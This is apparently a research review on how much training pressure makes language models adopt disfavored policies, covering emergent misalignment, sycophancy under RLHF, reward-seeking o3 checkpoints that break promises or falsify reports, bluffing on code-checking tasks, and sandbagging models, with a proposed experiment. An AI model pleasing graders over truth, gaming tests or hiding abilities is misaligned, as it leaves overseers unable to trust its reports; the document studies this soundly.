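*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) varied the evidence for a rule about the gender of pronouns while training models on simple stories. In the original stories, support for the rule outweighed support for the competing default by 7.91 to 1, and the rule survived in all three runs. Flipping 43.7% of the relevant pronouns lowered the ratio to 1.04 to 1. The rule then survived in one of three runs, and the models' average preference for it fell from 3.68 to 0.27 on the paper's scale, which is close to no preference. With only three runs, the true survival rate at that ratio could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

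### Keeping bad advice to one subject

In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on harmful examples from one area starts to behave badly in others. Training examples of bad medical advice fit both a narrow policy, which gives bad advice about medicine and behaves normally otherwise, and a general policy, which behaves badly on every subject. One research team found the narrow policy so disfavored that they needed a special penalty to teach it.

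They finetuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To teach the model to give bad advice only on medicine, they added examples of good advice on other subjects. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. They had to reduce the bad advice to a twelfth of the data to eliminate general misalignment, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had not really learned either policy.

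To apply pressure with the KL penalty, the team wrote parallel questions and answers on other subjects, such as finance. It applied the penalty only to these, so the model remained free to change its answers about medicine. With a strong enough penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

In principle, this setup has a break-even point. Let L be a policy's loss on the medical examples, K its KL divergence from the original model on other subjects, and λ the strength of the penalty. The two policies have equal total loss when

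λ* = (L_narrow − L_general) / (K_general − K_narrow).

If the general policy's loss is lower by 0.02 but its divergence is higher by 0.1, for example, then λ* is 0.2. The same λ means very different amounts of pressure for policies with different divergences, so a value of λ alone is not a price. (The team's best narrow steering vector used a λ of one million.)

The team did not measure how often runs learned each policy at different values of λ. With weaker penalties, some models appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the team scaled up the change that finetuning had made to the model. These models had learned the general policy in a form too weak to show in their answers. At higher values of λ, scaling up the change no longer revealed general misalignment. A researcher who classified the models by their ordinary answers would have counted some of them as having learned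 the narrow policy when they had not, and so underestimated the pressure needed to teach it.

The team compared the two policies' efficiency and stability to find out why the general one was favored. They tested three kinds of finetuning: a single vector added to the model's activations, small adapters, and larger adapters. Adapters are extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed.

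Efficiency here means reaching a low loss with a small change to the model. The team rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general policy consistently reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change.

For stability, they added noise to the learned weights using

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x is the original set of weights, y is random noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount. If y is the same length as x, then ε = 0.6 keeps 0.8 of the original and adds 0.6 of the noise, leaving the overall length unchanged. At every noise level they tried, the loss rose more for the narrow policy. The team also trained models to the narrow policy, removed the penalty and continued on the medical examples alone. The models went back to the general policy.

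A policy that tolerates noise probably occupies a wider region of weight space, so the volume argument would also give it the higher prior probability. However, none of these measurements is in units of odds. They also show that the general policy fit the training data better, with lower loss even on medical questions, so some of its advantage came from loss rather than inductive bias.

Surprisingly, a general policy of giving bad advice about everything fits medical examples better than a narrow policy designed for them. One of the researchers suggested that this is because the narrow policy must first detect whether a question is medical, and rare mistakes in doing so add a lot to its loss. Suppose the general policy always gives the expected words a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow policy gives them 0.55 on 95% of questions, but only 0.001 on the 5% it fails to recognize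 as medical. The narrow policy's average probability is higher, at 0.52, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.91.

A reader objected that models are good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another replied that the general policy has an advantage if the model is even slightly unsure, as with a question about jaw pain that might be dental. The team had not yet tested this explanation.

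The number of different examples also mattered. When the team trained repeatedly on only about four examples with the smallest adapter, or 15 to 25 with a larger one, models learned the narrow policy without any penalty, but they gave bad medical advice much less often and in some cases gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about measuring pressure by counting examples. The researchers induced misalignment by narrow finetuning, and a small number of good examples then removed it almost at once. This effect came largely from a difference in answer length, so the small number isn't good evidence that the break-even pressure for good behavior is tiny. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

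### Counting steps when the data favor neither policy

In April 2026, another team studied training that seemingly should not change anything. They finetuned instruction-following models on prompts where a second, simpler policy would behave identically, then checked whether the models had switched to that policy on other prompts.

One of their settings resembles the seventh-grade example. The training prompts ask the model to answer a school math problem correctly. The test prompts ask it to play a student who makes careless errors, and to include at least one arithmetic mistake. Following instructions and always answering correctly both fit every training example, but only a model that follows instructions will make mistakes on the test prompts. After finetuning on correct answers written by a different model, the model stopped making the requested mistakes.

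The other model also followed the instruction to make mistakes when it received the test prompts, so the finetuned model's behavior was not imitation of it. The team counted a switch only if the finetuned model kept more than 90% of its original score on a broad knowledge test, so the model had not become generally incompetent either.

The team compared four training methods, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Finetuning on another model's answers caused a switch in more settings than finetuning on the model's own earlier answers or either of two forms of reinforcement learning. The team later tightened the requirement by adding tests of difficult reasoning and instruction following. Finetuning on the model's own answers then did better than before because it damaged other abilities less.

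Larger models switched more readily than smaller ones. The team had expected the opposite, partly because earlier work had found that hidden behaviors survive training better in larger models. The team was not fully confident in the trend, because the best learning rate for this kind of training may depend on model size in ways they did not test.

They measured speed by counting training steps until the original behavior fell to 50% on the test prompts. To see how reliable the count was, they repeated several settings ten times with different random seeds and training orders. The counts varied enough in some settings that they adopted tentative error bars of a factor of four. If one setting takes 64 steps and another takes 150, the difference could be due to chance.

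Even a precise count of steps would not be a break-even pressure, because the training data contained no incentive for either policy over the other. The count measures how fast the bias acts. Suppose a model follows the original policy on 99% of test prompts, which is log odds of 4.6 nats, and each training step reduces the log odds by 0.05 nats. The model will reach 50% after 92 steps, or after 46 if a higher learning rate doubles the effect of each step. The bias favors the same policy in both cases, and a developer couldn't use either number to work out how much contrary evidence would stop the switch.

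To find the pressure needed, the team could add examples in which the model is asked to make a careless mistake and does, then raise the share of these examples until half of the training runs keep the original behavior. The 50% in the step count is the share of one model's answers at a given point in training, not a share of training runs.

It is not clear why neutral data change a model's behavior. The team's toy model of this effect was a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In a simple version, the output is w × flag + b, with w = 2 and b = 0, which gives 2 when the flag is 1 and 0 when the flag is 0. If the model is then trained only on cases where the flag is 1, with a target of 2, any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, but the penalty, w² + b², is smallest when w = 1 and b = 1. The output for a flag of 0 therefore rises from 0 to 1, although none of these training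 examples had a flag of 0.

In a language model, the penalty might likewise weaken whatever mechanism reads an instruction that never varies in training. This does not explain why that mechanism would weaken before all the other abilities that the training does not use. The team also considered whether models switch because ignoring the instruction slightly lowers the training loss. They rejected this as a general explanation because models also switched when trained on their own answers, where ignoring the instruction could not lower the loss. They suspect that no short theory covers all the cases.

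### Sensitivity to the wording of prompts

The team's results also changed with details irrelevant to any theory of honesty or obedience. A model trained on prompts with a tag specifying English still answered in English when the tag specified Spanish. When the team swapped the two languages, the model followed the new tag and answered in English. A model trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked to mention animals, but a model trained to mention elephants switched to cats when asked.

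Switches were especially common when the prompt contained a rule with two branches and a value that selected one of them. In one setting, the prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if a number was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise. After training only on numbers below 0.9, the model wrote like a seven-year-old whatever the number. When the team rewrote such prompts to request just one style, switches became much less common. Variety in training also helped preserve the original behavior. A model trained to follow tags for English, French and German went on to follow a tag for Spanish, but a model trained on tags for English, British English and Scottish English did not.

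Many safety experiments distinguish training from deployment with a small change in the prompt, such as a different tag or year. The team advises researchers to try paraphrases too, because they may otherwise be studying a case where behavior is unusually easy to change.

The same applies to break-even pressure. Suppose the harder problems in the seventh-grade experiment all carry the label "advanced". A measured pressure of 9 nats might then be specific to that label. If the researchers repeated the experiment with five wordings and got values between 3 and 20 nats, more runs with the first wording would only have given them a more precise estimate for that wording, which isn't the quantity they wanted to measure.

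### Converting one unit into another

The experiments differ in what they counted and also in what they took as the sign that a model had changed.

| Experiment | Unit of pressure | Amount needed | Sign of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | Share of disambiguating sentences | 0% to more than 1% | Most scores favor the grammatical rule |
| Lovering and colleagues | Share of counterexamples | 0% to 50%, or never | Test score above 0.99 |
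| Cruz and colleagues | Share of counterexamples | 1%, 5% and 50% in three tasks | High average reward on counterexamples |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of game levels | About 1% or 10% with ordinary training | High average reward on disambiguating levels |
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of sentences favoring a rule | Below 10% | Most of 80 runs learn the rule |
| Bad medical advice | Strength of a KL penalty | Up to 1,000,000 | No general misalignment, even when scaled up |
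| Neutral training data | Training steps | Varies, with fourfold error bars | Half of one model's answers |

Even the shares are hard to compare, because the sets differ in size. One percent is 20 examples in a set of 2,000, 100 in a set of 10,000 and 2,000 in a set of 200,000. If each example were worth 0.05 nats, they would be worth 1, 5 and 100 nats in total. But if training responds to average loss, as in the theorem about game levels, the same number of examples may have different effects in sets of different sizes.

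Counting training steps can also give a different result from counting relevant examples. The team that used neutral data diluted it with 90% ordinary instruction-following examples. In most settings, the models then needed more training examples in total before they switched, but fewer relevant ones.

For the smaller models, doing enough runs to convert examples into nats would not have taken much compute. Warstadt and colleagues did 3,471 finetuning runs in all, which would have been enough to estimate the slope for 13 combinations of model and task, with 50 runs at each of five levels.

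## Experiments on honest and evaluator-pleasing answers, from easy questions to hard ones

Most experiments on whether models answer hard questions honestly apply no pressure. Researchers train a model on questions that people can check, then test it on harder ones whose answers the researchers know. More recent work measures how far rewards push models toward pleasing whoever grades them. Researchers have rarely combined the two kinds of experiment, although break-even pressure depends on what both measure.

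### A test with French sentences

Christiano described one such test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. It uses a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text without a large set of translations. Researchers finetune the model to answer questions in English about French sentences. They choose a few kinds of knowledge, such as grammar, word meanings and tone, and pretend that people can check only grammar and word meanings. The model uses tone to predict French text, so it has learned something about tone. The experiment tests whether training the model to report what it has learned about grammar and word meanings also leads it to report what it has learned about tone.

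The researchers are only pretending that they can't check answers about tone, so they can ask bilingual speakers to grade them. Questions about tone may simply be harder than questions about grammar, so Christiano suggested comparing two models on the same category, one finetuned with that category and one without it. Researchers could also train a model on sentences at first-grade to eighth-grade reading levels and test it on college-level sentences.

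Christiano guessed that finetuning on two categories alone would fail, but that success was much more likely if the researchers also rewarded plausible answers in the third. For example, if the model is asked whether the author is angry or sad and replies that "en colère" means "angry", even an evaluator who knows no French can see that this is the wrong kind of answer. The researchers could also penalize answers that contradict one another. To pass every such check, a model would have to tell the truth or be very good at making things up. Since it has to tell the truth about grammar and word meanings anyway, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy to learn.

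A commenter objected that training a model to give plausible answers doesn't necessarily make them correct. They worried that it would hide the problem without fixing it, and put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Christiano replied that each check rules out some bad ways of answering, until few alternatives to answering truthfully remain. The commenter doubted this, because a model could be coherent no matter how inaccurate it was.

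Whether plausibility training adds pressure depends on how the evaluators treat true answers that surprise them. Suppose they reject 5% of true answers about tone because the answers sound odd, but accept every answer they would have guessed themselves. Over 1,000 questions, the evaluator-pleasing policy earns 50 more rewards than the honest one. Researchers who want a condition without pressure would have to measure this rejection rate first.

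Christiano's biggest concern was that honest answers about French are very close to text in the pretraining data, unlike convincing nonsense about French. This gives honesty an advantage that may disappear on questions no human can answer. The break-even pressure measured on French could therefore give too optimistic an estimate for those questions. He suggested also testing a model that plays the video game StarCraft and explains its play, with no text about StarCraft in its pretraining data. He put the chance of a strong positive result with French at about 50%, and expected ordinary failures of generalization to appear well before the evaluator-pleasing policy did.

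### From third-grade science to college exams

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran a large test of easy-to-hard generalization, mainly on Llama-2-70b. They used grade-school science questions, high school and college exam questions, trivia that requires combining several facts, and math word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways: grade level, expert rating, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how hard smaller models found the question. These measures correlated only weakly, so a question that was hard by one measure was often easy by another.

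Their main result is the share of a gap that easy training data closes:

(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

Each term is accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or not at all. If an untrained model scores 50%, one trained on hard questions 60% and one trained on easy questions 58%, easy data close 80% of the gap. In most experiments the share was between 70% and 100%. "Training" often meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Finetuning on 160 examples gave similar results, except on the math word problems, where easy data did worse.

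The version closest to the seventh-grade example trained models on third-grade science questions and tested them on college exams. With examples in the prompt, this closed 57% of the gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade questions. A model imitating a third grader should score about 25% on the college questions, the same as guessing among four options. The trained model did better than the untrained one, so it was not, on average, imitating a third grader.

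The labels were correct and nothing in the training rewarded a third grader's mistakes, so this result is evidence about the outcome at zero pressure. It suggests that the odds favor honesty in this setting, but it doesn't show how strongly.

Hase and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds. Even if all five runs were honest, the true share of evaluator-pleasing runs could be as high as 45%. More runs would not help much if they reported only the average. If honest runs score 60% on hard questions and evaluator-pleasing runs score 25%, one evaluator-pleasing run in 10,000 lowers the average by 0.0035 percentage points, which no test of ordinary size could detect.

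Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data, which is a version of Christiano's concern about French. A chess experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, raises the same concern. They finetuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions and tested them on hard ones. The models did well on the hard puzzles, but no better than before finetuning, and they had already seen games between strong players in pretraining. Finetuning on easy puzzles did not teach the models to play like beginners, but it was not the source of their skill on hard puzzles either.

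### Graders that prefer likely text

A model can also generalize well for reasons that have little to do with honesty. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which grade other models' answers. Each reward model had to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. The team built 69 pairs of training and test sets and divided each model's test accuracy by the accuracy it could reach when trained on the test task.

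For large changes in subject or difficulty, this ratio averaged 85% for a model with 30 billion parameters. For example, training on Python problems gave 84% accuracy on questions about US history. But a good answer about US history is usually helpful, true and similar to internet text, so a grader's scores could depend on any of these qualities.

Clymer and colleagues therefore built other test sets to separate following instructions from things that usually accompany it. Some contained common misconceptions or invited the grader to flatter the user. In others, the instruction included an offer of $100 to anyone who disobeyed it, and the reward models often preferred the disobedient response. The average ratio on these sets was 53%, about the same as guessing.

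The finetuned reward model picked the response to which the pretrained model assigned a higher probability on 70% of test examples, and picked the right response on 66%. Its behavior was therefore closer to preferring likely text than to preferring the response that follows the instruction. The researchers tested whether a correlation in the finetuning data had caused this preference and found little support for that. They suggested that features common in pretraining text may be easier for the model to detect.

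A third policy, preferring likely text, would answer textbook questions correctly but repeat popular mistakes elsewhere. Researchers who test only on textbook questions would count it as honest. Larger models did better on the large changes of subject but not, on average, on the sets designed to separate the policies.

Clymer and colleagues also point out that average accuracy is the wrong standard for a grader used to train another model. The model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the grader has to generalize well in the worst case.

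### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Burns and colleagues' main experiments do include finetuning pressure, although they weren't designed to vary it. The researchers finetuned larger models on labels from small models, which stood in for human evaluators. They took the gap between the small model's accuracy and the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it the larger model closed when trained on the small model's labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often closed more than half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually closed only about 10%.

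Every mistaken label is a disambiguating example that favors predicting what the supervisor would say. A supervisor with 60% accuracy makes 4,000 mistakes in 10,000 labels. At the illustrative 0.05 nats per example used earlier, these mistakes would add up to 200 nats, enough to overcome odds far longer than 10,000 to 1. But the students did better than their supervisors.

The most likely explanation is that the students could not predict most of the mistakes. If a student cannot predict which questions its supervisor will get wrong, an imitation policy gives the wrong label barely more probability than an honest policy does, so a mislabeled example is almost no evidence for imitation over honesty. In further tests, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Larger students also agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes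 than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

The students did learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task. One would expect this if evidence for imitation builds up as the student sees more labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and warns against training the stronger model for too long.

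Readers have disagreed about how much of the students' error came from imitating the supervisor. One reader estimated from the published charts that, when the supervisor was 60% accurate, the student repeated about 70% of the supervisor's mistakes. The reader attributed these repeated mistakes, 28% of all answers, to imitation. Another 6% of answers were errors on questions the supervisor got right. A second reader replied that the two models would often make the same mistakes anyway, because some questions are hard for both.

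The second reader has a good point, because the language tasks have only two possible answers, so a student and supervisor who are both wrong must agree. A fair estimate of imitation would subtract the mistakes of a student trained on correct labels. If that student also missed half of the questions the supervisor got wrong, imitation would account for 20 percentage points of the 70, or 8% of all answers.

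Burns and colleagues also tried pressure in the direction of honesty. They added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions when these conflict with the label:

loss = (1 − α) × (error against the supervisor's label) + α × (error against the student's own best guess).

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. The maximum α was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If imitation were the favored policy, researchers could raise α in steps and count the runs that stop imitating to find a break-even point in the other direction. The research group EleutherAI later found that stronger open models also outperformed their supervisors on 21 language datasets. Of the training changes it tried, only a variant of this term showed possible signs of consistent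 improvement.

### When a reward favors agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to score well on it, usually with a KL penalty. A reward learned this way can push the language model toward pleasing people without anyone intending it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. They call an answer sycophantic if it endorses a false belief in the user's message. Sycophancy in this sense is narrower than the evaluator-pleasing policy, but a rater who shares the user's false belief would reward both.

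Let p₁ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the false belief, and p₀ the probability that it corrects it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, where r is the reward and β the coefficient of the KL penalty, and let m₀ be the same average over its correcting answers. Under the best policy for this reward, the odds of agreeing are

(p₁ / p₀) × (m₁ / m₀).

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, and the pressure toward agreement is ln(m₁/m₀) nats. If the KL penalty is strong, agreement increases when agreeing answers score higher on average.

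With a weak penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the pressure. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0.4 and the other 10% have a reward of 1. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, at 0.46. The pressure toward agreement is −0.02 nats with β at 1, but 2.7 nats with β at 0.1. At the lower β, if the model agreed 20% of the time before training, the best policy would agree 79% of the time. If it agreed 0.01% of the time, the best policy would agree only 0.15% of the time.

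These averages also give the break-even point for answers. A bonus for agreeing makes the two kinds of answer equally likely when it equals

β × [ln(p₀/p₁) − ln(m₁/m₀)].

In the example that starts at 0.01%, the bonus would have to be about 0.65. Shapira and colleagues were interested in the opposite correction, the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement. That penalty is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0.27 here.

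The pressure can start with a mild preference among raters. In the usual reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time in every pair, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives 4.1 nats, which multiplies the odds of agreement by 58.

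Counting how often raters prefer agreement can be misleading, however, because the average log odds determine which answer the reward favors. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the false belief is dangerous. The average log odds are then −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction even though raters lean toward agreement in most pairs.

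To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the guess scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the rest.

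The experiment confirms the direction of the pressure but not the break-even formula. The formula also assumes unlimited data for the reward model. Like the earlier formula for two answers, it describes one model's answers rather than the share of runs that learn each policy.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To count policies, a researcher has to be able to tell them apart, even when the honest answer is also the answer the evaluator approves of. One way is to teach models opposing beliefs about what their grader and someone else want, as Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

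The researchers finetuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe what the grader and the users want but not how AI models behave, so the model has no behavior to copy. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or treat the prompt as a test.

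The documents need to give the grader and users opposing preferences because models infer one party's wishes from another's. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain style of code, this model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, so it adopted the style. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might follow it because it assumed users wanted the same thing.

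For a behavior f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other party does not) − logit R(other party wants f, grader does not),

where R is how often the model does f and logit means log odds. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of the reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, Δ rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints whenever one of the parties was the grader. It changed comparatively little for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

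The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one wanted the model to be honest and the other wanted it to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds (nats) |
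|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

The 4.2 nats measure how far a change of belief moves one model's answers, so they are not a break-even pressure. The pressure in this study came from the reinforcement learning itself, and its size in nats is unknown. The four checkpoints also come from a single run, so they show that this run moved toward the grader but not how many similar runs would.

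The method has weaknesses as a test of policy. The early model broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than it had before, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The team also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model might be caused by flaws in the documents. The method did give sensible results on two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one, the average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. On the other, which had seemed to learn cheating less thoroughly, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2.

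### Rewards that pay for errors the grader misses

Programs that grade code or math also make mistakes, and several studies from 2026 examine what these do to training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a simple model of them. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. If these errors do not depend on anything else about the answer, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

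1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones still gives right answers an advantage of 0.6. Such errors weaken the reward for honesty but reverse it only if the two rates add up to more than one. But an evaluator who shares a student's misconception always accepts the mistaken answer and rejects the correct one on problems the misconception affects, so the advantage on those problems is −1. The overall error rate therefore doesn't determine the pressure toward pleasing the evaluator.

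*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to errors in the rewards given by models that grade against a list of criteria. It doesn't examine which errors lead to which outcomes, so the result doesn't show what happens when the errors are systematic.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies systematic errors in the reward. If a set of tests fails to catch a particular wrong program, it will reward that program every time. The researchers trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks under two rewards, one with these gaps and one without, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds. Even with the gaps, the share of wrong programs that earned reward stayed flat over training, and both versions improved on the starting model.

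This is close to the proposer's experiment, but with only two levels of pressure. The gaps may also have had little in common across tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless for another, so there may have been no general policy for the model to learn. A seventh grader's misconceptions, in contrast, apply to whole classes of problems.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) comes closer to finding a break-even point. The model sees a Python function and answers CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give an input on which the function fails. The grader can check that input, but it can check an answer of CORRECT only by running tests, so the model earns the reward for calling a buggy function correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

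Suppose the tests miss 30% of bugs. On buggy functions, answering CORRECT then gets an average reward of 0.3, while the average reward for answering BUGGY equals the rate at which the model finds valid inputs. The reward therefore favors falsely answering CORRECT if that rate is 20%, and honestly answering BUGGY if it is 40%. Practice can raise the rate past 30%, but until then the reward pushes the model to stop answering BUGGY, which would end the practice. This is why the researchers call honesty a race. In a control condition, they rewarded inputs at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, and the share of valid inputs didn't rise.

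The break-even point in this example is the success rate at which the reward switches from favoring one verdict to favoring the other. A model may switch to bluffing because finding bugs is difficult, whatever its inductive bias. In the seventh-grade experiment, the researchers would want a model that can already solve the hard problems, so that differences in ability do not affect the result.

### A design for the missing experiment

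No published experiment appears to have raised a reward for the evaluator's mistakes in steps, finetuned many times at each step, and found the reward level at which half of the runs learn to please the evaluator. Such an experiment would be feasible with current open models, and the design below is one way to do it.

A model with about 7 billion parameters would be enough if it already solves most of the hard problems. Researchers would first finetune some copies on correct answers and others on the evaluator's answers, to confirm that the model can learn both policies. In the main experiment, each run would train a small adapter from different random starting weights, on a different selection of easy problems in a different order. Otherwise the runs might be too similar to count as separate outcomes.

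**Data.** Every run would include 2,000 easy problems with correct answers and 500 hard problems. The researchers would state in each prompt that a seventh grader is marking the work. The evaluator would be a program that applies misconceptions taken from studies of real students, such as adding fractions by adding the numerators and denominators separately. Each hard problem would therefore have a known correct answer and a known evaluator's answer. The researchers would use some misconceptions only for testing.

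The pressure would be the number of hard problems, out of the 500, on which the evaluator is wrong and the model is rewarded for giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator would be right on the rest. This keeps the amount and difficulty of the training data the same at every level of pressure. Changing the size of the reward instead is less reliable because the standard version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides rewards by their spread among the answers to each prompt. Doubling the reward therefore has no effect if only the evaluator's answer is rewarded.

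To test whether the measure works, researchers need a case in which they can count the prior odds directly as well as finding the break-even point. They could adjust the wording of the prompt until about 5% of runs produce evaluator-pleasing answers without any finetuning pressure, and then keep that wording throughout.

| Stage | Problems that reward the evaluator's mistake | Runs |
|---|---|---|
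| Ability check | None; finetuning on one kind of answer only | 10 |
| Search for the right range | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 | 35 |
| Measurement | Five levels, at which about 13% to 89% of runs please the evaluator | 250 |
| Direct count | 0 | 400 |

If the true share at zero pressure is 5%, the log prior odds are 2.9 nats. The direct count would give a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 3.4 nats, and a line fitted to the 250 runs under pressure would give a wider interval of about 2.1 to 3.7 nats. An experiment of this size would detect a 1.3-nat disagreement between the two methods about four times in five. If the methods agreed, researchers would have some reason to trust the fitted line in cases where the evaluator-pleasing policy is too rare to count.

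Each finished model would answer 200 new hard problems that involve the misconceptions left out of training. A run would count as honest if at least 80% of its answers were correct, as evaluator-pleasing if at least 80% matched the evaluator's answers, and otherwise as neither. The researchers would report how many runs fell into each category.

Experimenters should also repeat the test with a prompt saying that a mathematics professor will mark the work. A model that tries to please its evaluator should then give correct answers, while one that has only learned to make a seventh grader's mistakes should keep making them. The idea comes from Højmark and colleagues, though a model can more easily recognize a prompt as a test than a belief instilled by finetuning. Repeating the measurement stage with several wordings of the problems would show how much the break-even point depends on the prompt.

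## What it shows when the model fails to learn the disfavored policy

If a model stays honest despite a reward for errors, the proposer would count that as strong evidence of a favorable bias. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 10% of runs stayed honest if the bias was strong and 1% if it was slight, so one honest run multiplied the odds of a strong bias by 10. That calculation assumes the reward can change the model at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fault in the experiment keeps every run honest, whatever the bias. One honest run is then 28% likely if the bias is strong and 20.8% likely if it is slight, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.35. Two honest runs multiply them by just 1.04, because a shared fault is much more likely than a strong bias to produce two honest runs.

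Repeating the experiment therefore can't rule out a fault. Researchers have to look for each kind of fault separately.

### A model that cannot carry out the policy

The proposer conceded that GPT-4 might not be smart enough for the evaluator-pleasing policy. To answer like a seventh grader, a model has to know which mistakes seventh graders make and avoid making others. A model that cannot do this would not learn the policy under any reward, so we could not infer anything about its bias from the failure.

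The ability check in the design above tests for this skill by finetuning copies of the model on the evaluator's answers. Work on password-locked models, which Roger's *Password-locked models* (2023) introduced, suggests this may take very few examples. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, finetuning for many passes on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorize. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found that one correct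 demonstration of a task restored full performance in every model they had trained to underperform on it.

As the proposer recognized, passing this check shows only that the model can learn the policy. Every demonstration fits the evaluator-pleasing policy and contradicts the honest one, so the pressure is usually far above break-even. At the illustrative 0.05 nats each, 500 demonstrations add 25 nats, enough to overcome odds against the policy of either 100 to 1 or a billion to 1. Hubinger (2023) likewise argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that finetuning tests in general show whether a model can do something when people train it to, not how likely it is to do it by default.

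The number of demonstrations needed depends on the strength of the bias, how much each answer reveals, and how the model came to hide its ability, so we can't infer a weak bias from a small number alone. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models they had locked from the start of training as to unlock models they had locked by finetuning.

A model that lacked the skill can also pass the check, because the demonstrations may teach it the skill. One of Taylor and colleagues' models, Oak, underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity puzzles. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but a single demonstration raised it by about 35. Some models that were not hiding anything improved by 10 points on other tests. Likewise, training a copy on the evaluator's mistakes may teach it about mistakes that the model in the main experiment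 has to find by itself.

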